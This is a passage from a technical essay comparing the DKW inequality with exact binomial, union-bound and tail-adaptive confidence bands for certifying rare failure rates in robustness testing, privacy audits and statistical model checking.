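This criterion comes from Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, who used a Chernoff bound in a different way. They applied it to the size $Z$ of the output change rather than to a count of failures. If $d$ is half the gap between the top two classes, then for any $\lambda > 0$

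$$\Pr[Z \ge d] \le e^{-\lambda d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big].$$

We can write the expectation on the right as a function of $p$ for a count, but we don't know it for an output change. The method therefore estimates it from 30 batches of 200 transformed copies, takes the largest of the 30 resulting bounds and divides that bound by 0.9.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the standard deviation of $e^{\lambda Z}$ is about as large as its mean, and that assumption can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the output changes completely for one copy in 10,000 and not at all for the rest. A sample of 6,000 copies contains no failures 55% of the time, and the method then reports a bound of practically zero. The exact bound for 6,000 passes at $\delta = 0.001$ is 0.00115, and it requires no assumption about $Z$.

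### The smallest certifiable tail

The DKW floor also appears in recent work on *distributionally robust optimization*, which chooses the decision whose worst average loss over a set of plausible distributions is smallest. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) want this set to include distributions in which a small fraction of the data has been replaced by anything. If losses can be arbitrarily large, the worst average loss is infinite. They therefore allow replacements only within a *bulk* region, which must contain at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the original data, and bound the loss from the remaining tail separately.

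Here a "failure" is a data point outside the region. The method scores each point, for example by its distance from the centre of the data. It then uses $m$ fresh scores to pick the smallest cutoff at which the observed share inside, minus the two-sided DKW margin, is at least $1-\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below the margin, no cutoff qualifies, so the paper calls the margin "the smallest certifiable tail budget". Chen and colleagues recommend setting $\gamma$ about $10/m$ above the margin, which leaves around ten sampled scores outside the region.

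With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the smallest $\gamma$ the DKW rule allows is 0.043. But the tester fixes $\gamma$ before seeing the scores, so an order-statistic bound is enough, and it allows a $\gamma$ as small as 0.003. At the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.053, the DKW rule leaves ten scores outside the region and the order-statistic rule leaves about 40. The DKW region is therefore larger than necessary, and so is the worst-case loss computed over it.

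The floor rises further if the region has several parts. In an experiment on house prices, Chen and colleagues calibrate one part for the houses' features and another for the price, and split both $\gamma$ and $\delta$ between them. Each part then has its own floor. With two equal parts and the same $m$ and $\delta$, the smallest total $\gamma$ is 0.094 with DKW and 0.0074 with order statistics.

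### The robustness margin

So far each test input has either passed or failed, but we can also measure how large a perturbation it withstands. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) defines the *critical epsilon* of a correctly classified image as the largest size up to which no perturbation changes the network's answer. The *robustness margin* is a small quantile of the critical epsilon across images, usually the 5% quantile. One of these images, drawn at random, then has a 95% chance of being robust against *every* perturbation up to that size.

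Finding a critical epsilon requires a formal verification tool, which is slow, so samples are small. (Such tools often return only a lower bound on the critical epsilon, which errs on the safe side.) DKW does poorly with small samples. To get any lower bound on the 5% quantile with 95% confidence, a tester needs 600 images with DKW but only 59 with order statistics. With 59 images, the order-statistics bound is the smallest critical epsilon in the sample. With 200 images, it is the fifth smallest, while DKW still gives no bound because its margin of 0.087 exceeds 0.05.

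Kielhöfer and colleagues compare an order-statistic method with one that assumes the critical epsilons follow a log-normal distribution. The order-statistic method needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, while the log-normal method needed 100. I would trust the log-normal method more for ranking networks than for certifying one. The certificate depends on the extreme lower tail, where a sample of 100 images has only about five observations for checking the log-normal assumption.

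### Claims about many inputs at once

A tester may want to certify $N$ different images, each with its own random perturbations and its own failure probability. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. To keep the total within $\delta$, the tester gives each image a budget of $\delta/N$, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$ in both formulas:

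$$n_{\mathrm{DKW}} = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2p_0^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{exact}} \approx \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{p_0}.$$

For 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.001$, the union bound raises the logarithm from 6.9 to 16.1, so each image needs 2.3 times as many samples. A million images would only triple the sample per image. The ratio between the two methods stays at $1/(2p_0)$, but the total number of samples now includes a factor of $N$. Certifying a failure probability of 0.001 for all 10,000 images takes 161 million samples with the exact bound and 81 billion with DKW, if no sample fails.

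If the sample size per image is fixed instead, the union bound loosens DKW by a smaller factor than it loosens the exact bound, because the DKW margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm. In the running example, with no failures in 100,000 samples, the DKW bound rises from 0.0059 to 0.0090 and the exact bound from 0.000069 to 0.00016, so the ratio between them falls from 85 to 56.

PROVERO uses the union bound differently, to cover several tests of the same image. In the 687-fold setting, it divides its allowed error probability of 0.01 by about 13, which increases the sample size of each test by 56%.

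### When the inputs change after the test

All these guarantees are for the distribution $D$ from which the tester drew the inputs. Suppose the model then meets a different distribution $Q$, in which any input is at most $W$ times likelier than in $D$. Adding up the probabilities of all failing inputs gives

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{fail}] \le W\,\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{fail}] = Wp,$$

so the tester has to multiply the bound on $p$ by $W$. Without more information about $Q$, no smaller factor is safe, because the inputs that became $W$ times likelier may be exactly the ones that fail.

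With $W = 100$ and no failures in 100,000 samples, the DKW bound rises from 0.0059 to 0.59 and the exact bound from 0.000069 to 0.0069. Both grow by a factor of 100, but the exact bound is still useful, while the DKW bound allows a failure rate above one half.

The effect on sample sizes is larger. To guarantee a failure rate of $p_0$ after the shift, the tester must certify a rate of $p_0/W$ before it. Certifying this lower rate multiplies the exact sample size by $W$ and the DKW sample size by $W^2$. For $p_0 = 0.001$ and $W = 100$, the exact bound requires about 690,000 samples and DKW requires 35 billion.

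The same factor appears when a claim is about a subgroup of inputs. Restricting $D$ to a subgroup with probability $r$ makes each member $1/r$ times as likely. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) use this for inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. They bound the probability that an input is confidently classified and not robust, then divide by a lower bound on the probability of confident classification.

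Their guarantee needs no DKW margin. It holds for all pairs of confidence level and perturbation size at once, as long as the sample contains no counterexample for the chosen pair and enough inputs reach its confidence level. To show at 99.9% confidence that the joint probability is below 0.001 for every pair without a counterexample, their formula requires about 90,000 samples. That is 13 times the exact number needed for one pair chosen in advance, but 1/38 of the number DKW needs for a single score.

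A finite $W$ is a strong assumption because it rules out any input that $D$ could never have produced. If instead a fraction $c$ of the new inputs can be arbitrary, as in the model used by Chen and colleagues, the failure rate can be as high as $(1-c)p + c$. With $c = 0.01$, the zero-failure bounds of the running example become 0.0158 for DKW and 0.0101 for the exact bound. Most of the exact bound then comes from the arbitrary inputs, and more samples from $D$ can't reduce that part.

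## What a guarantee at every threshold is good for

In the comparisons so far, the exact binomial bound was tighter because the tester had fixed the threshold before sampling. Testers often look at the scores first and then decide which threshold to report. A bound for a single threshold then no longer holds with its stated confidence, but the DKW inequality does because it covers every threshold at once. The inequality also bounds quantities that depend on the whole distribution, such as an average loss.

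### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Suppose a company knows from years of use how often its old model fails at every threshold. An engineer tests a new model and looks for a threshold where the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is below the old model's rate. If the engineer finds one, the company announces that the new model is more robust at that threshold. But the two models in fact have the same distribution of safety margins, so any such announcement is false.

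Suppose there are two test inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, so that the Clopper–Pearson bounds are 0.776 after no failures and 0.975 after one. An engineer who fixes the threshold in advance makes a false announcement at most 5% of the time. An engineer who searches over thresholds makes one if both inputs pass some test that the old model fails more than 77.6% of the time, or if at least one input passes some test that the old model fails more than 97.5% of the time. Each event has probability 5%, and the probability that at least one happens is 8.9%.

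With two inputs, the DKW margin is 0.865, so the bound is 0.865 if neither input fails and above 1 if one does. The search now succeeds only if both inputs pass a test that the old model fails more than 86.5% of the time, which happens with probability 1.8%. The DKW inequality limits the chance that the bound is false at even one threshold, so the guarantee holds however the engineer picks the threshold.

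Searching over thresholds becomes riskier as the sample grows, because a larger sample can distinguish more thresholds. In the running example ($n = 100{,}000$, $\delta = 0.001$), the Brownian-bridge approximation gives a chance of about 4.5% that the Clopper–Pearson bound is false for at least one threshold with a true failure rate between 1% and 99%. This is 45 times the stated error probability.

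Some ways of choosing a threshold from the data are harmless. If the engineer decides beforehand to use the threshold at which exactly 10 sampled inputs fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound for 10 failures is still valid. This is the order-statistic bound again, with a count fixed in advance and a threshold that depends on the sample. The guarantee no longer applies if the engineer compares several counts and keeps the one that gives the most favorable result.

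### Selection bias in privacy audits

Auditors of *differential privacy* have made this mistake in published work. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the distribution of models it produces. A privacy parameter limits this change, and smaller values mean more privacy. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors check these privacy guarantees.

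In the standard audit, the auditor trains many models with a particular record and many without it, and gives each model a score that tends to be higher if the training data included the record. An attack guesses "included" whenever the score reaches a threshold. Let $U_+$ and $U_-$ be upper confidence bounds on its false positive and false negative rates. In one version of differential privacy, the parameter $\mu$ means that the two kinds of model are at least as hard to tell apart as two standard normal distributions whose means differ by $\mu$. A successful attack therefore proves that

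$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-U_+) - \Phi^{-1}(U_-).$$

If this lower bound exceeds the promised $\mu$, the auditor reports a violation.

Many auditors compute the bound at every threshold with Clopper–Pearson intervals and report the largest. When the error rates are estimated, the largest bound often comes from the threshold where sampling error raised it most. Several papers justify the practice by noting that all thresholds give the same $\mu$ for normally distributed scores, but this is true of the exact error rates, not the estimated ones.

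Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect on simulated normal scores with known $\mu$, running 10,000 audits in each setting at a nominal error rate of 5%. With $\mu = 2$, the largest bound exceeded the true value in 1.8% of audits with 100 scores of each kind, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. More data therefore made the reported bound less reliable, even with a correct implementation.

With DKW the error rate was at most 0.07%. It was this low partly because the auditors bounded the two error rates separately, which kept the error rate to at most 0.29% even when they fixed the threshold in advance. Each bound allows for a deviation of 1.96 standard deviations, but the two deviations are independent and rarely occur together. If the standard deviations are equal, the two margins add up to 2.77 standard deviations of the combined deviation, which a normal variable exceeds 0.28% of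 the time.

The paper also plots interval sizes across thresholds. The fixed DKW margin is unusable at very low or very high false positive rates. The alternative is a union bound over thresholds listed in advance. For 2,000 scores of each kind and a total error budget of 5%, the margins above the observed false positive rate are:

| Observed false positive rate | Clopper–Pearson, uncorrected | Clopper–Pearson, 100 listed thresholds | DKW |
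|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

DKW is therefore the better choice if the useful thresholds are near the middle, and the union bound is better in the tails. Recomputed results from earlier audits are consistent with this. An audit by Cebere and colleagues uses the more common privacy parameter, $\varepsilon$. For a promised $\varepsilon$ of 1, DKW gave a lower bound of 0.49 and the union bound gave only 0.20. For a promised $\varepsilon$ of 24, where the attack makes far fewer errors, DKW gave 16.9 and the union bound gave 18.2.

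Another audit, by Jagielski and colleagues, shows the effect of the DKW floor. Its lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is essentially $\ln\big((1-U_-)/U_+\big)$, divided by four because the training data contain four copies of the record. With 1,000 scores of each kind and 99% confidence, $U_+$ and $U_-$ are both at least the DKW margin of 0.051, so DKW can't give a lower bound above 0.73 however good the attack is. For a promised $\varepsilon$ of 8, DKW gave 0.70, with almost no variation over 16 repetitions, while the union bound gave 1.04.

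Across the audits that had picked the best threshold without correction, the best valid method gave bounds 5% to 93% lower than the original bounds. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that part of this drop comes from the valid methods being conservative, not from bias in the original bounds. They found that no method was always best, and suggest *K-fold selection* as a default. It splits the scores into five parts, picks a threshold on one part, and computes a bound on the other four using a fifth of the error budget. It repeats this for each part and reports the largest of the five bounds.

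The DKW inequality also requires independent samples, so it doesn't apply to some audits. To save computation, newer audits train a single model with many test records and score each one. These scores aren't independent because they all depend on the same model.

### The price of listing thresholds in advance

For rare failures, a union bound costs very little. As with many images, listing $M$ thresholds replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. If the model never fails at a threshold, the upper bound there is about

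$$\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the running example, this is 0.000138 for a thousand thresholds and 0.000207 for a million. The union bound would be as large as the DKW bound only if the list had about $10^{253}$ thresholds.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | $k = 0$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | 0.000069 | 0.000241 | 0.0110 | 0.5049 |
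| Clopper–Pearson, 1,000 thresholds | 0.000138 | 0.000344 | 0.0116 | 0.5075 |
| DKW, all thresholds | 0.00588 | 0.00598 | 0.0159 | 0.5059 |

DKW is better than the list of 1,000 thresholds only in the last column, where the difference is less than 0.002. With fewer than ten thresholds, the union bound is at least as good as DKW, even for a model that fails half the time.

A list also gives bounds at thresholds between its entries. A stricter test can't have a lower failure rate, so the upper bound at one entry also applies to every threshold between it and the next less strict entry. This makes the bound only slightly looser if the entries are close together, and a fine grid is practical because the correction for using $M$ thresholds grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

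Often the thresholds are obvious beforehand. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, certify how likely a trained agent is to reach a user-chosen performance level on a new task. One of their examples uses 250 sampled tasks and 99% confidence. If the agent reaches a given level on all 250, and that level is one of ten chosen in advance, the union bound limits the chance of missing it on a new task to 2.7%, while DKW gives 9.6%. These figures ignore the further uncertainty from estimating the agent's performance on each task.

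A tester who doesn't know which thresholds are of interest can use half of the sample to choose one and the other half to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. With no failures in the running example, this bound is 0.000138, the same as for a list of a thousand thresholds. Confidence bands that narrow in the tails, such as the Berk–Jones band, need neither a list nor a split. Wanting to choose a threshold after seeing the data is therefore a reason to avoid an uncorrected Chernoff bound, but for rare failures it isn't a strong reason to accept the DKW margin.

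### Bounding an average loss

The case for DKW is stronger when the quantity of interest is not a failure rate. Suppose each test produces a loss between $a$ and $b$, such as an aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the tester wants an upper bound on the average loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true distribution function is nowhere more than $\varepsilon$ below the empirical one. The largest mean consistent with this comes from moving the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample with the lowest losses to the worst value, $b$.

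If $\bar x$ is the sample average and $\bar x_{\text{low}}$ the average of the lowest share $\varepsilon$, the mean is therefore at most

$$\bar x + \varepsilon\,(b - \bar x_{\text{low}}).$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives $\bar x + \varepsilon(b-a)$ with the same $\varepsilon$. The DKW bound is never larger, because it moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the losses from their actual values to $b$, and no loss is below $a$. Hoeffding's bound is what this would give if those losses were all at $a$.

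For a lower bound, we move the highest share $\varepsilon$ to $a$. The distance between the two bounds is then

$$\varepsilon\,\big[(b-a) + (\bar x_{\text{high}} - \bar x_{\text{low}})\big],$$

where $\bar x_{\text{high}}$ is the average of the highest share $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's interval has width $2\varepsilon(b-a)$. So DKW halves the width if all losses are equal, and gains nothing if the sample has at least a share $\varepsilon$ at each extreme.

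*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares DKW with Hoeffding's inequality in *statistical model checking*, which simulates random runs of a formally specified system to estimate its properties. With 500,000 runs on each of 44 benchmark instances, Hoeffding's intervals for the mean reward were on average (geometric mean) 1.72 times as wide as DKW's, close to the maximum ratio of 2.

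The paper acknowledges that the benchmarks favoured DKW. The upper limit $b$ was the largest reward in any state times the number of steps, which is usually far more than a run collects. Most of the gain was therefore in the lower bounds, and the upper bounds were similar to Hoeffding's.

The KL form of the Chernoff bound would do well here too, but the experiment doesn't include it. Suppose rewards can range from 0 to 100, and all 500,000 runs return 1. At 95% confidence, the intervals are 0.81 to 1.19 with Hoeffding, 0.998 to 1.19 with DKW, and 0.96 to 1.04 with the KL form. The KL interval is by far the shortest, although DKW has the highest lower bound. If the tester needs an upper bound on a small average loss, DKW has the same problem as with a small failure rate.

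An advantage of the DKW lower bound over the KL form is that it doesn't use the upper limit $b$ on rewards. Even if rewards have no upper limit, the tester can set the largest fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observed rewards to zero and get a valid lower bound on the mean. In the same benchmarks, the distance between this bound and the true mean fell by a factor of 2.6 on average for every tenfold increase in runs, while a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall by a factor of 3.2.

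An *upper* bound on the mean of an unlimited loss is impossible without further assumptions, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample can determine the mean. Budde and colleagues give an example in which an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 runs accounts for the entire mean. Textbook 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true mean in only about 39% of samples of 500 runs. The other 61% is the chance that all 500 runs miss the outcome, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero.

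For a single probability, the same paper recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson, which requires the most runs when the probability is near one half.

### Averaging over the worst cases

A mean can hide a small number of disasters. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. To bound it from a DKW band, we again move a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample to the worst value $b$, but now average only over the worst share $c$. If $T$ is the average loss in the worst share $c-\varepsilon$ of the sample, the bound is

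$$\frac{\varepsilon\,b + (c-\varepsilon)\,T}{c}.$$

The share we move now makes up $\varepsilon/c$ of the average. In the running example, that is 5.9% for the worst 10% of cases and 59% for the worst 1%. If $c$ is below $\varepsilon$, the bound is $b$.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* gives an example with rewards, where the worst cases are the lowest rewards and the lowest possible reward is 0. In one benchmark with 100 runs, the worst 30% all had a reward of 1, so the estimated CVaR was 1. The DKW margin was about 0.136, which is 45% of that worst 30%. Replacing that share with zeros lowers the CVaR to 0.55, so the interval was 0.55 to 1.

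If the tester fixes both $c$ and a cutoff $t$ before sampling, there is a way around this. The average loss in the worst share $c$ can't exceed $t$ plus the average excess over $t$ within that share. Counting the excess of all cases can only increase the total, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR} \le t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(X-t,\,0)]}{c},$$

where $X$ is the loss. The expectation on the right is an ordinary mean of a bounded quantity, and the KL form applies to it. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 losses are 0.3, the rest are 0, and the maximum possible loss is 1. For the worst 1%, the DKW bound is 0.71. With $t = 0.3$, the KL form gives 0.305.

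In return, one DKW band gives the tester bounds on the mean, on every quantile away from the extremes, and on the CVaR for every $c$. These bounds all hold simultaneously without splitting the error budget. The quantile bounds don't require a known range of losses. A single band is useful when several people will use the same test data to answer different questions that aren't yet known.

### Certifying an average confidence score

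Randomized smoothing usually counts a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99% confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) instead averages the confidence scores and certifies a radius within which no change to the image can push the average below a chosen level. The paper compares a certificate that uses only the mean score with one that uses DKW to bound the distribution of scores.

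Suppose the true average score is at least $e$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we know nothing else, the worst case is a network that gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. After a change of length $r$, the average is then at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(e) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

as for votes. The second certificate picks thresholds $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_m$ and treats each one as a vote of its own, in which a noisy copy votes yes if its score is at least $s_j$. DKW gives lower bounds $p_j$ on all the vote shares simultaneously. Each share can fall only as far as the flat-boundary argument allows, and adding up the steps gives an average of at least

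$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

In an example from the paper, the score is 0.55 for every noisy copy, so no shift can change the average and the true radius is infinite. The mean-only certificate must also hold if the score is 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest. With 100,000 samples and $\delta = 0.001$, it guarantees an average above one half only up to 0.11σ, while the DKW certificate reaches 1.18σ.

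On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same sample size and error budget and the smoothing networks from Cohen and colleagues, the DKW certificate also certified clearly more images than the mean-only certificate, for example at a radius of 0.25 with $\sigma = 0.25$. The mean-only certificate used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin equals the one-sided DKW margin, so a looser margin can't explain the difference. For CIFAR-10, the mean-only certificate mostly did worse even when Kumar and colleagues replaced its lower bound with the raw sample average, which no reasonable lower bound would exceed.

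So the gain comes from using the distribution of scores, and DKW is only one way to do that. The experiment compares DKW with a bound on a mean and doesn't test rare events. But the certificate depends on a rare event, since the DKW margin allows 0.6% of the copies in the flat example to score 0. The thresholds in the experiments are at fixed ranks of the sorted scores, so exact binomial bounds with a union bound over the ranks would also be valid. With 100 ranks, these bounds would raise the radius in the flat example from 1.18σ to 2.35σ.

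### Checking again as samples arrive

DKW covers every threshold, but only for one sample size fixed in advance. A tester who computes the band after 1,000 samples, dislikes the result, then draws more samples and recomputes it has two chances to get a false bound. Each further repetition adds to the chance of error.

Budde and colleagues tested a common stopping rule that recomputes a normal-approximation interval after each sample and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Across the 44 benchmarks, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean as little as 72% of the time. This is partly due to the normal approximation, but they found that Clopper–Pearson intervals can also fall short of their stated confidence under the same rule. The width of these intervals depends on the results, so the rule tends to stop when the estimate is off in a particular direction. The DKW margin depends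 only on $n$ and $\delta$, so stopping when it reaches a target is the same as fixing the sample size in advance.

A tester who uses the scores to decide when to stop needs a confidence sequence, and Voráček explains how much this loosens the bound. If we give every sample size its own share of the error budget, the shares must shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, which adds a term of order $\ln n$ to $\ln(1/\delta)$. But a bound computed at one sample size remains valid later and is still reasonably tight when the sample has doubled. Updating the bound only when the sample size is a power of two therefore reduces the extra term to order $\ln\ln n$, the best possible rate.

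*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* extends DKW in a similar way, but its schedule widens the margin more. Stage $i$ uses $n_0 i^2$ samples in total, where $n_0$ is the starting size, and has an error budget of $\delta/2^i$. With $n_0 = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the hundredth stage has ten million samples and a one-sided margin of 0.0020, which is 3.3 times the margin for a single look. Doubling the sample at each stage, with Voráček's budget shares of $1/(j(j+1))$, would make the margin only a third larger than for a single look after 8.2 million samples.

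Looking at many thresholds and checking repeatedly are separate sources of error, and a tester who does both has to correct for both. For rare failures, the bound stays small if the tester chooses the thresholds and sample sizes in advance. With 1,000 thresholds and 20 sample sizes, there are 20,000 combinations, and a union bound over all of them increases the log term from $\ln(1/\delta) = 6.9$ to 16.8. With no failures after 100,000 samples, the bound is 0.00017, about a thirty-fifth of the DKW bound for a single check.

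## Confidence bands that narrow in the tails

For rare failures, even a union bound over a million listed thresholds is much tighter than the DKW inequality. A *variance-adaptive band* is also tighter than DKW for rare failures, and it holds at all thresholds simultaneously. It narrows where the distribution function $F$ is near 0 or 1, but is somewhat wider than the DKW band in the middle.

### A margin proportional to the standard deviation

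At a single threshold $t$, the observed failure rate $\hat F(t)$ has standard deviation $\sigma(t)/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma(t) = \sqrt{F(t)(1-F(t))}$. Ideally the margin would be proportional to this at every threshold. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove that this is almost possible. There are constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ such that for every

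$$\Delta \ge c_0\,\frac{\ln\ln n}{n},$$

with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-c_1\Delta n}$,

$$|\hat F(t) - F(t)| \le \sigma(t)\sqrt{\Delta} \quad\text{for every } t \text{ with } \sigma^2(t) \ge \Delta.$$

In the same notation, the DKW inequality has $\sqrt\Delta$ on the right-hand side. The new factor $\sigma(t)$ is 0.1 for a test that the model fails 1% of the time.

The condition $\sigma^2(t) \ge \Delta$ excludes thresholds where the expected number of failures is below about $n\Delta$. With so few failures, the error can be as large as the failure rate itself. But a stricter test can't have a lower failure rate, so a bound at the edge of the permitted range also limits everything beyond it. This gives a version for all thresholds, with different constants:

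$$|\hat F(t) - F(t)| \le \Delta + \sigma(t)\sqrt\Delta.$$

If the model never fails, the resulting upper bound is proportional to $\Delta$, so it shrinks almost like $1/n$, whereas the DKW bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

A bound at a single threshold only requires $\Delta$ to be at least a constant divided by $n$. Bartl and Mendelson show that the extra factor $\ln\ln n$ is unavoidable for a simultaneous bound of this form. Roughly, the errors at failure rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on are nearly independent, and there are about $\ln n$ such scales. The largest of $\ln n$ independent normal variables is typically around $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard deviations. The factor $\ln\ln n$ grows slowly, from 2.4 for a hundred thousand samples to 3.1 for ten billion.

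Nobody can compute a certificate from this theorem because, like the original DKW inequality, it leaves its constants unspecified.

### Splitting the failure rates into ranges

The proof splits the failure rates into ranges that halve each time (1/2 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/8, and so on). After about $\log_2 n$ ranges, the rates are of order $1/n$. Within each range the variance changes by at most a factor of about two, so a single margin works for the whole range.

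To find that margin, Bartl and Mendelson need a bound that uses the variance. For one threshold, *Bernstein's inequality* gives a margin with two terms, one proportional to the standard deviation and one of order $1/n$. For a whole range of thresholds, they use an inequality by Talagrand, which adds a third term for the average size of the largest error in the range.

The third term, the average largest error, is at most a constant times the standard deviation at a single threshold. As we raise the threshold, sampled points enter the count one at a time, and the proof reduces the error to a random walk. For failure rates below $2^{-\ell}$, this walk has about $n2^{-\ell}$ steps. A random walk's largest distance from its start is typically of the same order as its final distance, so the average largest error is at most $4\sqrt{2^{-\ell}/n}$.

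A union bound then combines the ranges. There are about $\log_2 n$ of them, so each is allowed an error probability of $\delta/\log_2 n$. This adds $\ln\log_2 n$ to $\ln(1/\delta)$, which produces the double logarithm.

### Explicit constants

Reeve gets explicit constants by replacing Talagrand's inequality with his gambling argument for the DKW inequality. For a narrower range of failure rates, he only has to choose the gambler's parameter $\lambda$ to suit the least favourable rate in that range. His main theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all gaps in the range are simultaneously at most the largest margin that the Chernoff bound gives for a single threshold there.

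A tester who decides before sampling that only failure rates up to 1% matter does not need a union bound. In the running example, the single-threshold margin at 1% is about 0.00115, so with 99.9% confidence, $F(t) \le \hat F(t) + 0.00115$ wherever $F(t) \le 0.01$.

The tester doesn't know in advance which thresholds have a true failure rate below 1%, but can identify enough of them from the observed rates. Under the same guarantee, any threshold with a true failure rate of 1% or more has an observed rate of at least 0.00885, so any threshold with a lower observed rate must have a true rate below 1%. The margin for these thresholds is a fifth of the DKW margin, and lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to 0.00035.

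To cover the whole distribution, Reeve sorts the thresholds into ranges by the size of their margins. Within a range, the margin varies by at most a factor $\beta > 1$, which the tester chooses before sampling. There are at most $\lceil\log_\beta n\rceil$ ranges on each side of the middle, so the logarithmic term becomes

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2\lceil\log_\beta n\rceil}{\delta}.$$

The running example has 34 ranges when $\beta = 2$, so $h = \ln(34{,}000)/100{,}000 = 0.000104$. For a single threshold, the corresponding term is $\ln(1{,}000)/100{,}000 = 0.000069$. The union bound over ranges increases the logarithmic term by only about half.

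Reeve states the result for $\hat F - F$. Reversing the scores turns it into an upper bound on failure rates. Writing $p$ for $F(t)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every threshold satisfies

$$p - \hat F(t) \le \max\left\{\frac{3\beta}{9+2h}\left(\sqrt{18h\,p(1-p)+h^2} - h(1-2p)\right),\ \frac1n\right\}.$$

When many inputs fail, the right-hand side is close to $\beta\sqrt{2h\,p(1-p)}$, which is proportional to the standard deviation. When none fail, solving for $p$ gives approximately

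$$p \le \left(2\beta^2 - \tfrac23\beta\right)h.$$

With $\beta = 2$ this is $6.7h$, or 0.0007, which is about an eighth of the DKW bound but still ten times the single-threshold bound. Most of the remaining gap comes from the factor $\beta$, because every threshold in a range gets a margin large enough for the worst one.

A smaller $\beta$ reduces that loss and creates more ranges, but the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of ranges. With $\beta = 1.03$ there are 780 ranges, $h$ rises to 0.000136, and the zero-failure bound falls to 0.00019.

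### The Berk–Jones band

We can avoid ranges by giving each possible failure count its own binomial bound. Berk and Jones proposed the underlying test in 1979, and Owen turned it into a confidence band in 1995. I describe the one-sided version with exact binomial tails because it is easiest to relate to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The Berk–Jones method computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound $b_k$ for every count $k$ from 0 to $n-1$, all at the same error level $s$. The band has height $b_k$ at every threshold where $k$ inputs fail. If $s$ were equal to $\delta$, the chance that at least one bound is false would exceed $\delta$, so the method lowers $s$ until that chance is exactly $\delta$.

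As with DKW, we only need to calculate this chance for uniform random numbers. The bound $b_k$ fails when the $(k+1)$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers exceeds it. That order statistic has a *beta distribution*, whose tail can be written as a binomial tail, so some papers define the method with beta tails. Software can compute the probability that at least one order statistic crosses its bound and find $s$ by bisection.

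A plain union bound over all $n$ counts would set $s = \delta/n$, which is smaller than necessary because neighbouring bounds tend to fail together. For the running example, the Brownian-bridge approximation with an adjustment for small counts gives $s$ of roughly $\delta/200$. Covering every threshold therefore loosens each bound about as much as a union bound over 200 thresholds chosen in advance.

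| Upper bound on the failure rate | $k = 0$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | 0.000069 | 0.000241 | 0.0110 | 0.5049 |
| Berk–Jones (approximate) | 0.00012 | 0.00032 | 0.0115 | 0.5070 |
| Reeve, $\beta = 1.03$ | 0.00019 | 0.00039 | 0.0118 | 0.5085 |
| Reeve, $\beta = 2$ | 0.00070 | 0.00090 | 0.0132 | 0.5144 |
| DKW | 0.00588 | 0.00598 | 0.0159 | 0.5059 |

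The bounds in all rows except the first hold at every threshold. With no failures, the Berk–Jones bound is less than twice the single-threshold bound and about a fiftieth of the DKW bound. It stays below the DKW bound for failure rates up to about 23%. Between 23% and 77%, the DKW band is narrower, by at most 0.0011 in the running example. At a failure rate of 50%, the Berk–Jones margin is about 18% wider than the DKW margin.

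For large samples and a continuous $F$, the DKW band fails to contain $F$ almost as often as its confidence level allows, so a band with the same confidence that narrows in the tails can't also be narrower everywhere else.

### The Dümbgen–Wellner band

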